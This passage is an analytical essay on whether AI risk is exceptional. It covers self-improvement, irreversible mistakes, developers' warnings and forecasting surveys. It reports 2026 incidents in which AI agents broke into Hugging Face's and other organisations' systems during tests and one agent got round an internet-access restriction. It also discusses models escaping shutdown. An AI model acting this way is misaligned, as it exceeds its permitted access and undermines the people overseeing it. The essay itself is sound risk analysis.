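Clark writes that AI was useless for developing AI a few years ago, then sped up programmers slightly, and by late 2025 was improving parts of its own successors. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected that within two to ten years each generation of AI would build a better one, until none of the limits sceptics point to still held.

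Many ordinary technologies help make more of themselves. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers design new computer chips on computers that contain older ones. AI would be unusual only if each improvement came noticeably faster than the last and this went on for a long time.

Suppose AI's ability, by some measure, doubles in the first 12 months. If each further doubling takes 10 percent longer than the last, ten doublings take about 16 years. If each takes 20 percent less time than the last, ten doublings take about four and a half years, and even an unlimited number would fit into five. Nothing can double without limit, but people who disagree only slightly about whether progress gets harder or easier can predict very different futures.

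Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress in AI to get harder. They cite a study of 241 academic subjects by Johan Chu and James Evans, who found that new ideas have more trouble displacing old ones in fields that publish more papers. They also argue that the need to learn in the real world limits the speed of progress. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn through crashes.

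The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars were slow to arrive because their software needed far too many examples, and that future software may need fewer. One reader, who teaches people to ride motorcycles, objected that the teenager may have a head start. He says that beginners steer correctly in a way that few of them could explain. Perhaps evolution supplied part of the skill, and programmers will have to supply that part some other way.

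Narayanan and Kapoor also think a burst of progress in the laboratory would matter less than it seems, because both harm and benefit come mainly from use, and use spreads slowly. But AI companies can use their own systems without a hospital committee or regulator approving each new use. The AI Futures Project also expects governments and armed forces to be important early users, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. Their evidence is good for hospitals and factories, but much weaker for the places where the AI Futures Project expects the trouble to start.

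Rapid self-improvement would undercut the presumption that AI will turn out well, because it would leave people too little time to find and fix mistakes. It wouldn't show that AI will do more harm than good, because it could also speed up medical progress.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Trial and repair works only if people can recover from the first mistakes. The AI Futures Project wants to be ready for a world where people get "exactly one chance" to deal with the largest risk from AI.

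Few ordinary technologies can lead to an irreversible mistake. Irreversibility weakens the presumption and makes an error more harmful, though not more likely. The greater harm can justify guarding against an exception even when it is unlikely.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where more observations probably wouldn't reduce the uncertainty much.

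The AI Futures Project denies that the two kinds of risk are so different, and argues that neglecting speculative risks would be a mistake even if they were. It cites the economist Tyler Cowen's description of the debate about Covid on 3 March 2020. "Growthers" extrapolated the spread of the virus, while "base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes that fast. The base-raters were wrong, and the example shows that a lack of proof was a bad reason to assume that Covid was safe. It is no reason to side with the growthers every time, since the base-raters would have been right about swine flu in 1976.

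A risk that is probably zero can still be large on average. If there is an 80 percent chance that the true risk is zero and a 20 percent chance that it is 30 percent, the average risk is 6 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject these numbers, because they think AI risk has no useful reference class and no precise model from which to calculate a probability. But if past technologies give no basis for estimating the probability of catastrophe, Narayanan and Kapoor can't use them to show that it is low.

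Caution can also do irreversible harm. Barnett would accept a one-year delay in AI if it lowered the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but he would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by only one. He estimates that nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in those ten years. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the world's eight billion people.

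His figure depends on how many lives AI would save. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to save more of the people now alive than it lets die. If AI would have saved one in ten, the threshold falls to 0.075 points. People who also value future generations would accept a still smaller reduction in risk. Barnett thinks they shouldn't, partly because the AI systems that replaced us might build a civilisation of their own.

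### Warnings from the people who build it

Clark says that he is "deeply afraid" of the technology his company sells. Such a warning is unusual, but it isn't obvious how strongly it suggests that the technology is dangerous. Companies that made leaded petrol, asbestos and cigarettes spent decades denying the danger, so even makers of very harmful products seldom warn people about them, and makers of harmless products hardly ever do. If 4 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second issued such warnings, a warning would have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the product being very harmful, but nobody has measured either figure.

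The closest precedents come from science. Some physicists who worked on the atomic bomb correctly warned that it was dangerous. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some of their own experiments that combined genes from different species. Those methods have since given diabetics a reliable supply of insulin, and the epidemics that some people feared have not happened.

According to Fudzilla's *AI does not want to kill you claims venture capitalist* (2023), Andreessen thinks large technology companies promote fear of AI because they expect to profit from it. He borrows the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" from Prohibition, when America's ban on alcohol pleased both religious campaigners and the criminals who sold it illegally. Such a motive would make the companies' warnings less credible, but it gives no reason to think that AI is safe. The same suspicion applies to Andreessen,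 who invests in AI companies and would lose money if governments restricted them.

A better reason for caution is that many developers were worried before they started. Clark remembers walking around OpenAI's office with Amodei in the early days, both a little frightened because the path to very powerful AI seemed clear. People who expected AI to be powerful and dangerous were more likely than others to join these companies. Their warnings today partly repeat what they already believed, so ten worried developers provide much weaker evidence than ten independent witnesses would.

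A warning carries more weight if it comes from someone who rarely gives one. Suppose a habitual critic objects to 90 percent of harmful technologies and 60 percent of the rest. She is only 1.5 times as likely to object to a technology if it is harmful. An enthusiast who objects to 20 percent of harmful technologies and 2 percent of the rest is 10 times as likely to object if the technology is harmful, so his objection is stronger evidence of harm, even though he objects to few of the harmful ones.

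Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told 80,000 Hours that his essay "My techno-optimism" describes an anti-technology view, an accelerationist view and his own. He thinks most technology has been very good for people, but that AI needs special care because it could produce minds more capable than ours.

Clark is a less clear example, although he calls himself "a true technology optimist". He uses the phrase for people who think it is possible to build AI that can do most of what human minds can do, and who expect it to be powerful and perhaps to come soon. Such a person could still expect the result to be terrible. Clark also says that he is optimistic about making AI work for people, but that success isn't certain.

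Developers' warnings rebut the presumption if they come from knowledge that outsiders lack, such as the results of unpublished tests. If developers are only repeating the other four reasons, their warnings add little.

### What the reasons have in common

All five reasons assume that AI will become very capable. Barnett points out that the benefits depend on the same assumption. AI that could invent molecular machines might use them to kill everyone, but it might also cure ageing. Persuading a sceptic that AI will be extremely powerful therefore raises the stakes, but doesn't show that AI will do more harm than good.

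Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. They think people can stop very capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. The AI Futures Project doubts this, and would rather make sure that the systems don't want to harm anyone.

The reasons differ in what else they assume, and in how they would defeat trial and repair:

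| Reason | Does AI need goals that its makers did not intend? | Why people might not repair the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursues goals and resists correction | Yes | The system hides the fault or prevents changes |
| AI replaces human judgement | No | Nobody competent is still checking |
| AI improves itself | No | Change comes faster than people can respond |
| Mistakes are irreversible | Only in some cases, such as a takeover | The first mistake does too much damage |
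| Developers warn of catastrophe | In many of the warnings | Developers mostly give one of the explanations above |

If several reasons share a premise and it is false, they all fail, which limits how much support they can provide together. But if the premise is true, each separate reason makes the conclusion more likely. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI becomes capable enough for these reasons to matter, and that if it does, each of the first four has an independent 10 percent chance of making trial and repair fail. The chance that at least one of them does so is then 34 percent if AI becomes that capable, and 17 percent overall.

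The probability that AI is an exception also depends on how often a powerful technology does more harm than good when people can't repair its mistakes. If that happens 30 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for ordinary technologies, the overall probability is about 6 percent. If it happens 60 percent of the time, the probability is 11 percent. If the four reasons are one reason in different words, with a single 10 percent chance, the 30 percent assumption gives an overall probability of about 2.5 percent instead of 6.

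The inputs are invented, but they show that evidence about whether people can still correct capable systems would change the result a great deal.

### Whether any evidence could count against the claim

*But AI is Different*, an anonymous blog post from May 2026, calls the claim that AI is different "self-sealing" because believers can use it to answer any objection. If someone observes that rulers have controlled hostile populations for thousands of years, believers reply that those populations were human and had limited power. If someone observes that people and chimpanzees don't pursue a single goal at any cost, or that computing power limits how fast AI can improve, they reply that a more intelligent system would pursue such a goal or find a way round the limit. The author thinks this is why informed people with the same facts put the risk anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2.

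Some arguments about superintelligence deserve the complaint, because a system with unspecified powers can be assumed to overcome any obstacle. The five reasons as stated above deserve it less, because researchers can test whether a system resists correction, and companies can measure how much AI speeds up their research. If capable systems went on accepting correction for many years and progress didn't accelerate, people who find these reasons convincing should become less worried, and they should say in advance that they would.

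The post also claims that philosophical arguments predict the world badly. Its main example is the Russian revolutionaries, who debated at length but missed what economists now consider important about economic growth. A single example can't show how often such arguments fail. One reply under the post, from an account that describes itself as an AI agent, notes that if nobody can predict an unprecedented system by reasoning about it, nobody can be confident that it resembles earlier technologies either.

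Barnett complains instead that people hold AI to a standard they use nowhere else. Nobody would start a disastrous war because of benefits expected over the next billion years, since nobody can predict that far ahead. Yet some people would delay AI for the sake of people who might live in the distant future, even though the delay would do great harm to people alive now.

He is right that this would be a double standard if its supporters applied it only to AI. But governments sometimes spend money now to protect people in the remote future. American safety rules for the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain cover a million years. The amounts are tiny compared with the cost of delaying AI for a decade, so the example shows only that AI isn't the sole case. The complaint also doesn't apply to people who fear that AI will kill people alive today.

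Barnett adds that he can't find a clear historical case where general caution before a momentous change proved right. The ozone layer is at least a partial example. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs in 1978, based on a chemical theory, and scientists didn't report the hole over Antarctica until 1985. Barnett prefers a "presumption of liberty", under which people may innovate unless someone shows good reason to stop them. That rule is about who has to justify themselves, so someone could accept it and still think that AI will probably go badly.

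### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skill. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Anthropic disclosed in late July that its own models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly.

Software has escaped its maker's control before. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a program that spread to thousands of computers, far more than he intended. But Morris wrote his program's methods of breaking in, whereas the agents in the 2026 incidents worked out their own. That makes the 2026 incidents harder to explain as ordinary accidents, and they are some of the best evidence so far that AI systems will take harmful steps nobody asked for.

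These incidents are weaker evidence that AI systems have lasting aims of their own. METR, a group that tests AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be finding out how the test was scored. The boat did something similar when it collected points instead of finishing the race. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that badly behaved systems would fail in testing, before anyone trusted them with important work, and these did. But that prediction was reassuring only because people expected any harm to stay inside the test.

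The developers then slowed down. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to *Path to Astra*, its September account of the months before a major release. Later in September, OpenAI announced a much wider pause after an agent got round a restriction on internet access, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved a release planned for October.

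Both sides could have expected this, so it shouldn't change the odds between their views much. Barnett thinks companies fix their products because failures are bad for business, and carmakers also recall faulty cars. People who consider AI an exception can say the makers were frightened enough to give up revenue. The evidence does weaken Andreessen's suspicion, because a company that only wanted to profit from fear would have less reason to hold back a product. The second incident also suggests that the first round of repairs was incomplete, although aircraft makers often needed several attempts too.

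On 12 September Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate. His warning adds little, since he has worried about AI for at least ten years, but his proposal casts some doubt on Barnett's trust in ordinary business incentives, because a company that could safely slow down alone would not need its rivals to agree. This would hardly surprise Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe how steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies neglected safety until regulation made all of them pay for it, and who regard both the problem and its solution as familiar.

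Evidence from ordinary businesses supports them more directly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, a share no higher than the year before. Figures like these are strong evidence against a sudden transformation of the whole economy, but we can learn little from them about AI companies themselves, where self-improvement would have to begin.

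The most relevant result here is Anthropic's finding that AI has not produced a sustained twofold speed-up in the company's progress. This can be true even if AI does a large part of the work. If AI instantly completed tasks that used to take half of a research project's time, and everything else took as long as before, the project would go twice as fast. A smaller speed-up means that people, experiments and computers still need more than half the original time. This might be either an early stage of self-improvement or a technology that stays useful and ordinary. If the speed-up passed twofold and kept growing, the second explanation would become much harder to defend.

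## Forecasts and surveys: how people with different priors judged AI

Since 2022, one research group has asked people on both sides of the debate about AI for numerical forecasts. Without numbers, they can argue for years and not find out how far apart they are or which of them predicts better.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in a contest to forecast dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about political events at most two years away. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers took them through four stages of discussion. They encouraged participants to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other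 people's forecasts.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3 percent. The specialists' odds were about eight times as high, so two independent reasons with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would have closed the gap. Yet after four months neither group had persuaded the other much. The specialists also gave higher probabilities of extinction from nuclear weapons and disease, so part of the difference was not specific to AI, although the groups differed most on AI.

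In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander wrote that the two groups should have been able to converge on good predictions, but didn't. He suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that they needed more than a couple of months to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. One participant who did know the arguments, Peter McCluskey, admitted that he had mostly forgotten that smart people still thought recent progress in AI was hype, and that he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed.

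### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested Alexander's explanation in April and May 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, such as AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of the concerned group. Because the researchers picked people who disagreed, the results don't represent the views of forecasters or specialists in general.

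The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, where the two had to summarise each other's views. By the end, each group could list the other's main arguments much as the other group did. Alexander's explanation therefore looks weak, at least for these 22 people.

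The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of population or output that lasts at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Moving from 0.12 to 20 percent would take a likelihood ratio of about 208, slightly less than the combined ratio of five independent reasons with a ratio of 3 each.

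Even this small convergence had little to do with persuasion. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4 weeks before the project began.

The size of the gap also depends very much on which outcome people forecast:

| Outcome | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant | Concerned group's odds divided by sceptics' |
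|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecasts) | 0.12 percent | 20 percent | 208 |
| AI kills over 60 percent of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1 percent | 32 percent | 47 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6 percent | 35 percent | 6.5 |
| At least one of those outcomes within 1,000 years | 30 percent | 40 percent | 1.6 |

The "very bad outcomes" in the last two rows are extinction, the loss of half the population, and a world where people on average rate their lives below 4 out of 10. The sceptics thought such outcomes were fairly likely eventually, but they didn't expect them soon and thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. The median concerned participant said AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

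A person can be extremely sceptical about extinction this century and still be quite worried about AI. One of the sceptics wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### Questions that might change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked what would change people's minds. They and the participants suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would shift someone's estimate of the risk, and turned the best into forecasting questions. Almost all of these were about events before the end of 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

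The crux expected to reduce the disagreement most was whether METR, the group that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to remove, on average, about 5 percent of the disagreement.

They illustrate this with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2 percent and would hardly change that estimate whatever METR found. Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9 percent, which would rise to 30.5 percent if METR found these abilities and fall to 19.4 percent if it didn't. A positive finding would therefore widen the gap between them to about 30 percentage points, and a negative one would narrow it to about 19. Blake thought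 a positive finding had a 15 percent chance, and Yael 31.5 percent. Using a compromise probability of about 22 percent, the researchers calculated that the gap would shrink by about one point on average.

Yael expects, on average, to stay at 22.9 percent, because weighting the two possible results by Yael's own probabilities gives 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9. The same is true of anyone whose probabilities are consistent, because a person who expects to be less worried in 2030 should be less worried already. So a question can be expected to narrow a gap in percentage points only if the two people disagree about what the answer will be. When they agree about the next few years and disagree about the rest of the century, no question about the next few years will look like a good crux.

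A sceptic who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance that he will later raise that estimate to 1 percent, since a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent estimate already accounts for the full 0.1 percent. So he isn't necessarily stubborn if he can't name anything likely to change his mind. It is fairer to ask whether he can name something unlikely that would.

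The median sceptic said that a positive finding by METR would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1 percent, but gave the finding only a 1 percent chance. The median concerned participant gave it a 25 percent chance and would have kept their risk estimate at 25 percent afterwards, partly because some in that group thought the finding would show that safety tests were working. If both groups responded as they said they would, a positive finding would cut the ratio between their odds from about 333 at the start of the project to about 33. This is only a rough guide, because the medians may come from different people. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't answer the question by itself, because breaking into a company's systems is not the same as resisting attempts to switch the agents off. But the sceptics had said that real demonstrations of this sort would count for more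 with them than theory.

For each group, the most informative question that would be settled before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. One question named five alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and asked whether at least three of them would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6 percent, while the median sceptic's would not change. One sceptic said that these researchers didn't convince him now, so he wasn't sure why he should follow them if they changed their minds.

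People are also not very good at predicting how events will change their estimates. The concerned group mostly said that particular new policies would make little difference, but several members later lowered their estimates because of the political response to AI. The researchers also asked this group how likely existential catastrophe would be if there were two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. The median answer was 37 percent after about ten minutes' thought, and 17 percent when the researchers asked again and allowed about an hour.

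### Different priors or different weights

The researchers asked participants only for their current estimates, so we can't tell where each person started or how far the arguments had moved them. A sceptic at 0.1 percent might have started there and been unmoved by the arguments for doom, or might have started at 0.01 percent and raised the estimate tenfold because of them.

The participants' writing suggests that the groups differed in both. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether it is more extraordinary to claim that AI will kill everyone or that people will go on living safely beside something more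 intelligent than they are.

The sceptics also distrusted any long chain of theoretical reasoning about the future, while the concerned group was more willing to follow one.

A participant called Teshi noticed a habit that affects both the prior and the weight. Sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that must go right for it to survive. If a sceptic thinks extinction takes four steps, each with a 20 percent chance, the risk is 0.16 percent. If a concerned person thinks survival takes three safeguards, each with a 93 percent chance of working, all three work about 80 percent of the time, which leaves a risk of about 20 percent. These numbers are invented and none looks extreme, but the resulting risks are close to the medians of the two groups.

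Both calculations assume that the steps are independent, which is probably false. An AI system that has already deceived its makers and escaped their control is more likely than average to do further harm, and a government that manages one safeguard well will probably manage the next. The sceptic's 0.16 percent becomes 20 percent if his four steps always happen together or not at all, and the concerned person's 20 percent falls to 7 percent if the three safeguards always succeed or fail together. Trying both methods is a useful check, because a large difference between the answers means that at least one of the lists is flawed.

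Expectations about AI's future capabilities explain much less of the gap. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group that AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, at 20 percent against 10.

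The sceptics' failure to move doesn't show that they double counted their low prior by using it to discount the arguments and then applying it again. They had already discussed AI in the tournament, so they may have learned little new in another eight weeks, and the concerned group hardly changed its mind in response to argument either. A better test would be whether sceptics trust long theoretical arguments equally little on subjects where they have no strong opinion. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest research along these lines. If sceptics distrusted such arguments only when they were about AI, double counting would be a likely explanation.

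### What the forecasters got right by 2025

By the middle of 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
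| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5 percent | 20.1 percent |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 percent | 2.3 percent |

Both the superforecasters and the specialists underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters expected the Olympiad gold in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030.

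The specialists gave each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four had largely the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If we count them as one, the ratio is about 2.5 to 1, which still favours the specialists' view, but only modestly.

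Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists on green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. Forecasters who expected faster progress were more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology, so neither group was the better one to trust on every technology.

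Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: assume nothing will change, or assume the current trend will continue. Many questions favored these rules because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it showed no advantage over extrapolating the trend.

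The trend rule's success suggests a compromise between the two sides, which is to extrapolate from the current rate of change. Presuming that things change slowly works badly when they are already changing fast, and extrapolation accounts for fast change without needing a theory of what causes it.

### The forecasts of 2026

In 2025 the Institute began regularly surveying a panel of several hundred specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

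Experts may be underestimating AI progress again, as they did in 2022. In a survey published in February 2026, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that results since the survey closed suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. Someone whose forecasts have repeatedly been too low has a reason to raise the next one before hearing any new argument, just as a company can lower the forecasts of a planner who usually overestimates sales.

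Summaries of these surveys can also mislead. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Institute's post made superforecasters sound more impressed by AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. The company has an interest in the matter, and its complaint is about forecasting rather than programming.

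The next update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covered artificial general intelligence, demandingly defined as AI that does better than leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than experts in 2022, but they no longer stand out in this way. The questions and some of the people are different, so the change may not mean that events persuaded the superforecasters.

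### What a record on capability says about harm

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between how well people did on the resolved questions and how worried they were about long-term risks. Trusting the more accurate forecasters about extinction therefore doesn't settle how worried to be, because they held much the same range of views as the less accurate ones.

One reason is that being wrong about how fast AI will advance need not change a person's estimate of harm. Suppose the median sceptic, whose estimate was 0.12 percent and who was 90 percent sure that AI would surpass people at most mental work by 2100, became certain of it. If nothing else in his view changed, his estimate would rise only to 0.13 percent. Nearly all of his optimism comes from what he thinks such systems would do and how people would respond.

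People disagree even about whether the same surprising event should raise or lower their estimate of risk. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a year of world economic growth above 15 percent before 2070, ten of the 22 participants said it would raise their estimate of existential risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that AI was dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

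The record matters more to sceptics whose view depends on AI developing slowly. The median sceptic gave a 7.6 percent chance of a very bad outcome before 2100 and a 12 percent chance in the century after that. If sceptics with these estimates came to expect everything a hundred years sooner, they should put the chance for this century at roughly 20 percent. Sceptics who expect people to keep control of AI, however early it comes, have no such reason to change their minds.

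Forecasts of harm are also much harder to test. A 20 percent risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 0.3 percent a year. Someone who believed that in 2023 would have given humanity about a 99 percent chance of surviving the next three years, and a sceptic would have given it nearly 100 percent. Our survival so far therefore favours the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01.

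More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and specialists 9 percent. The METR question will resolve at the end of that year. It comes closer to testing the dispute about harm because it is about whether AI systems can escape the people who are supposed to correct them.
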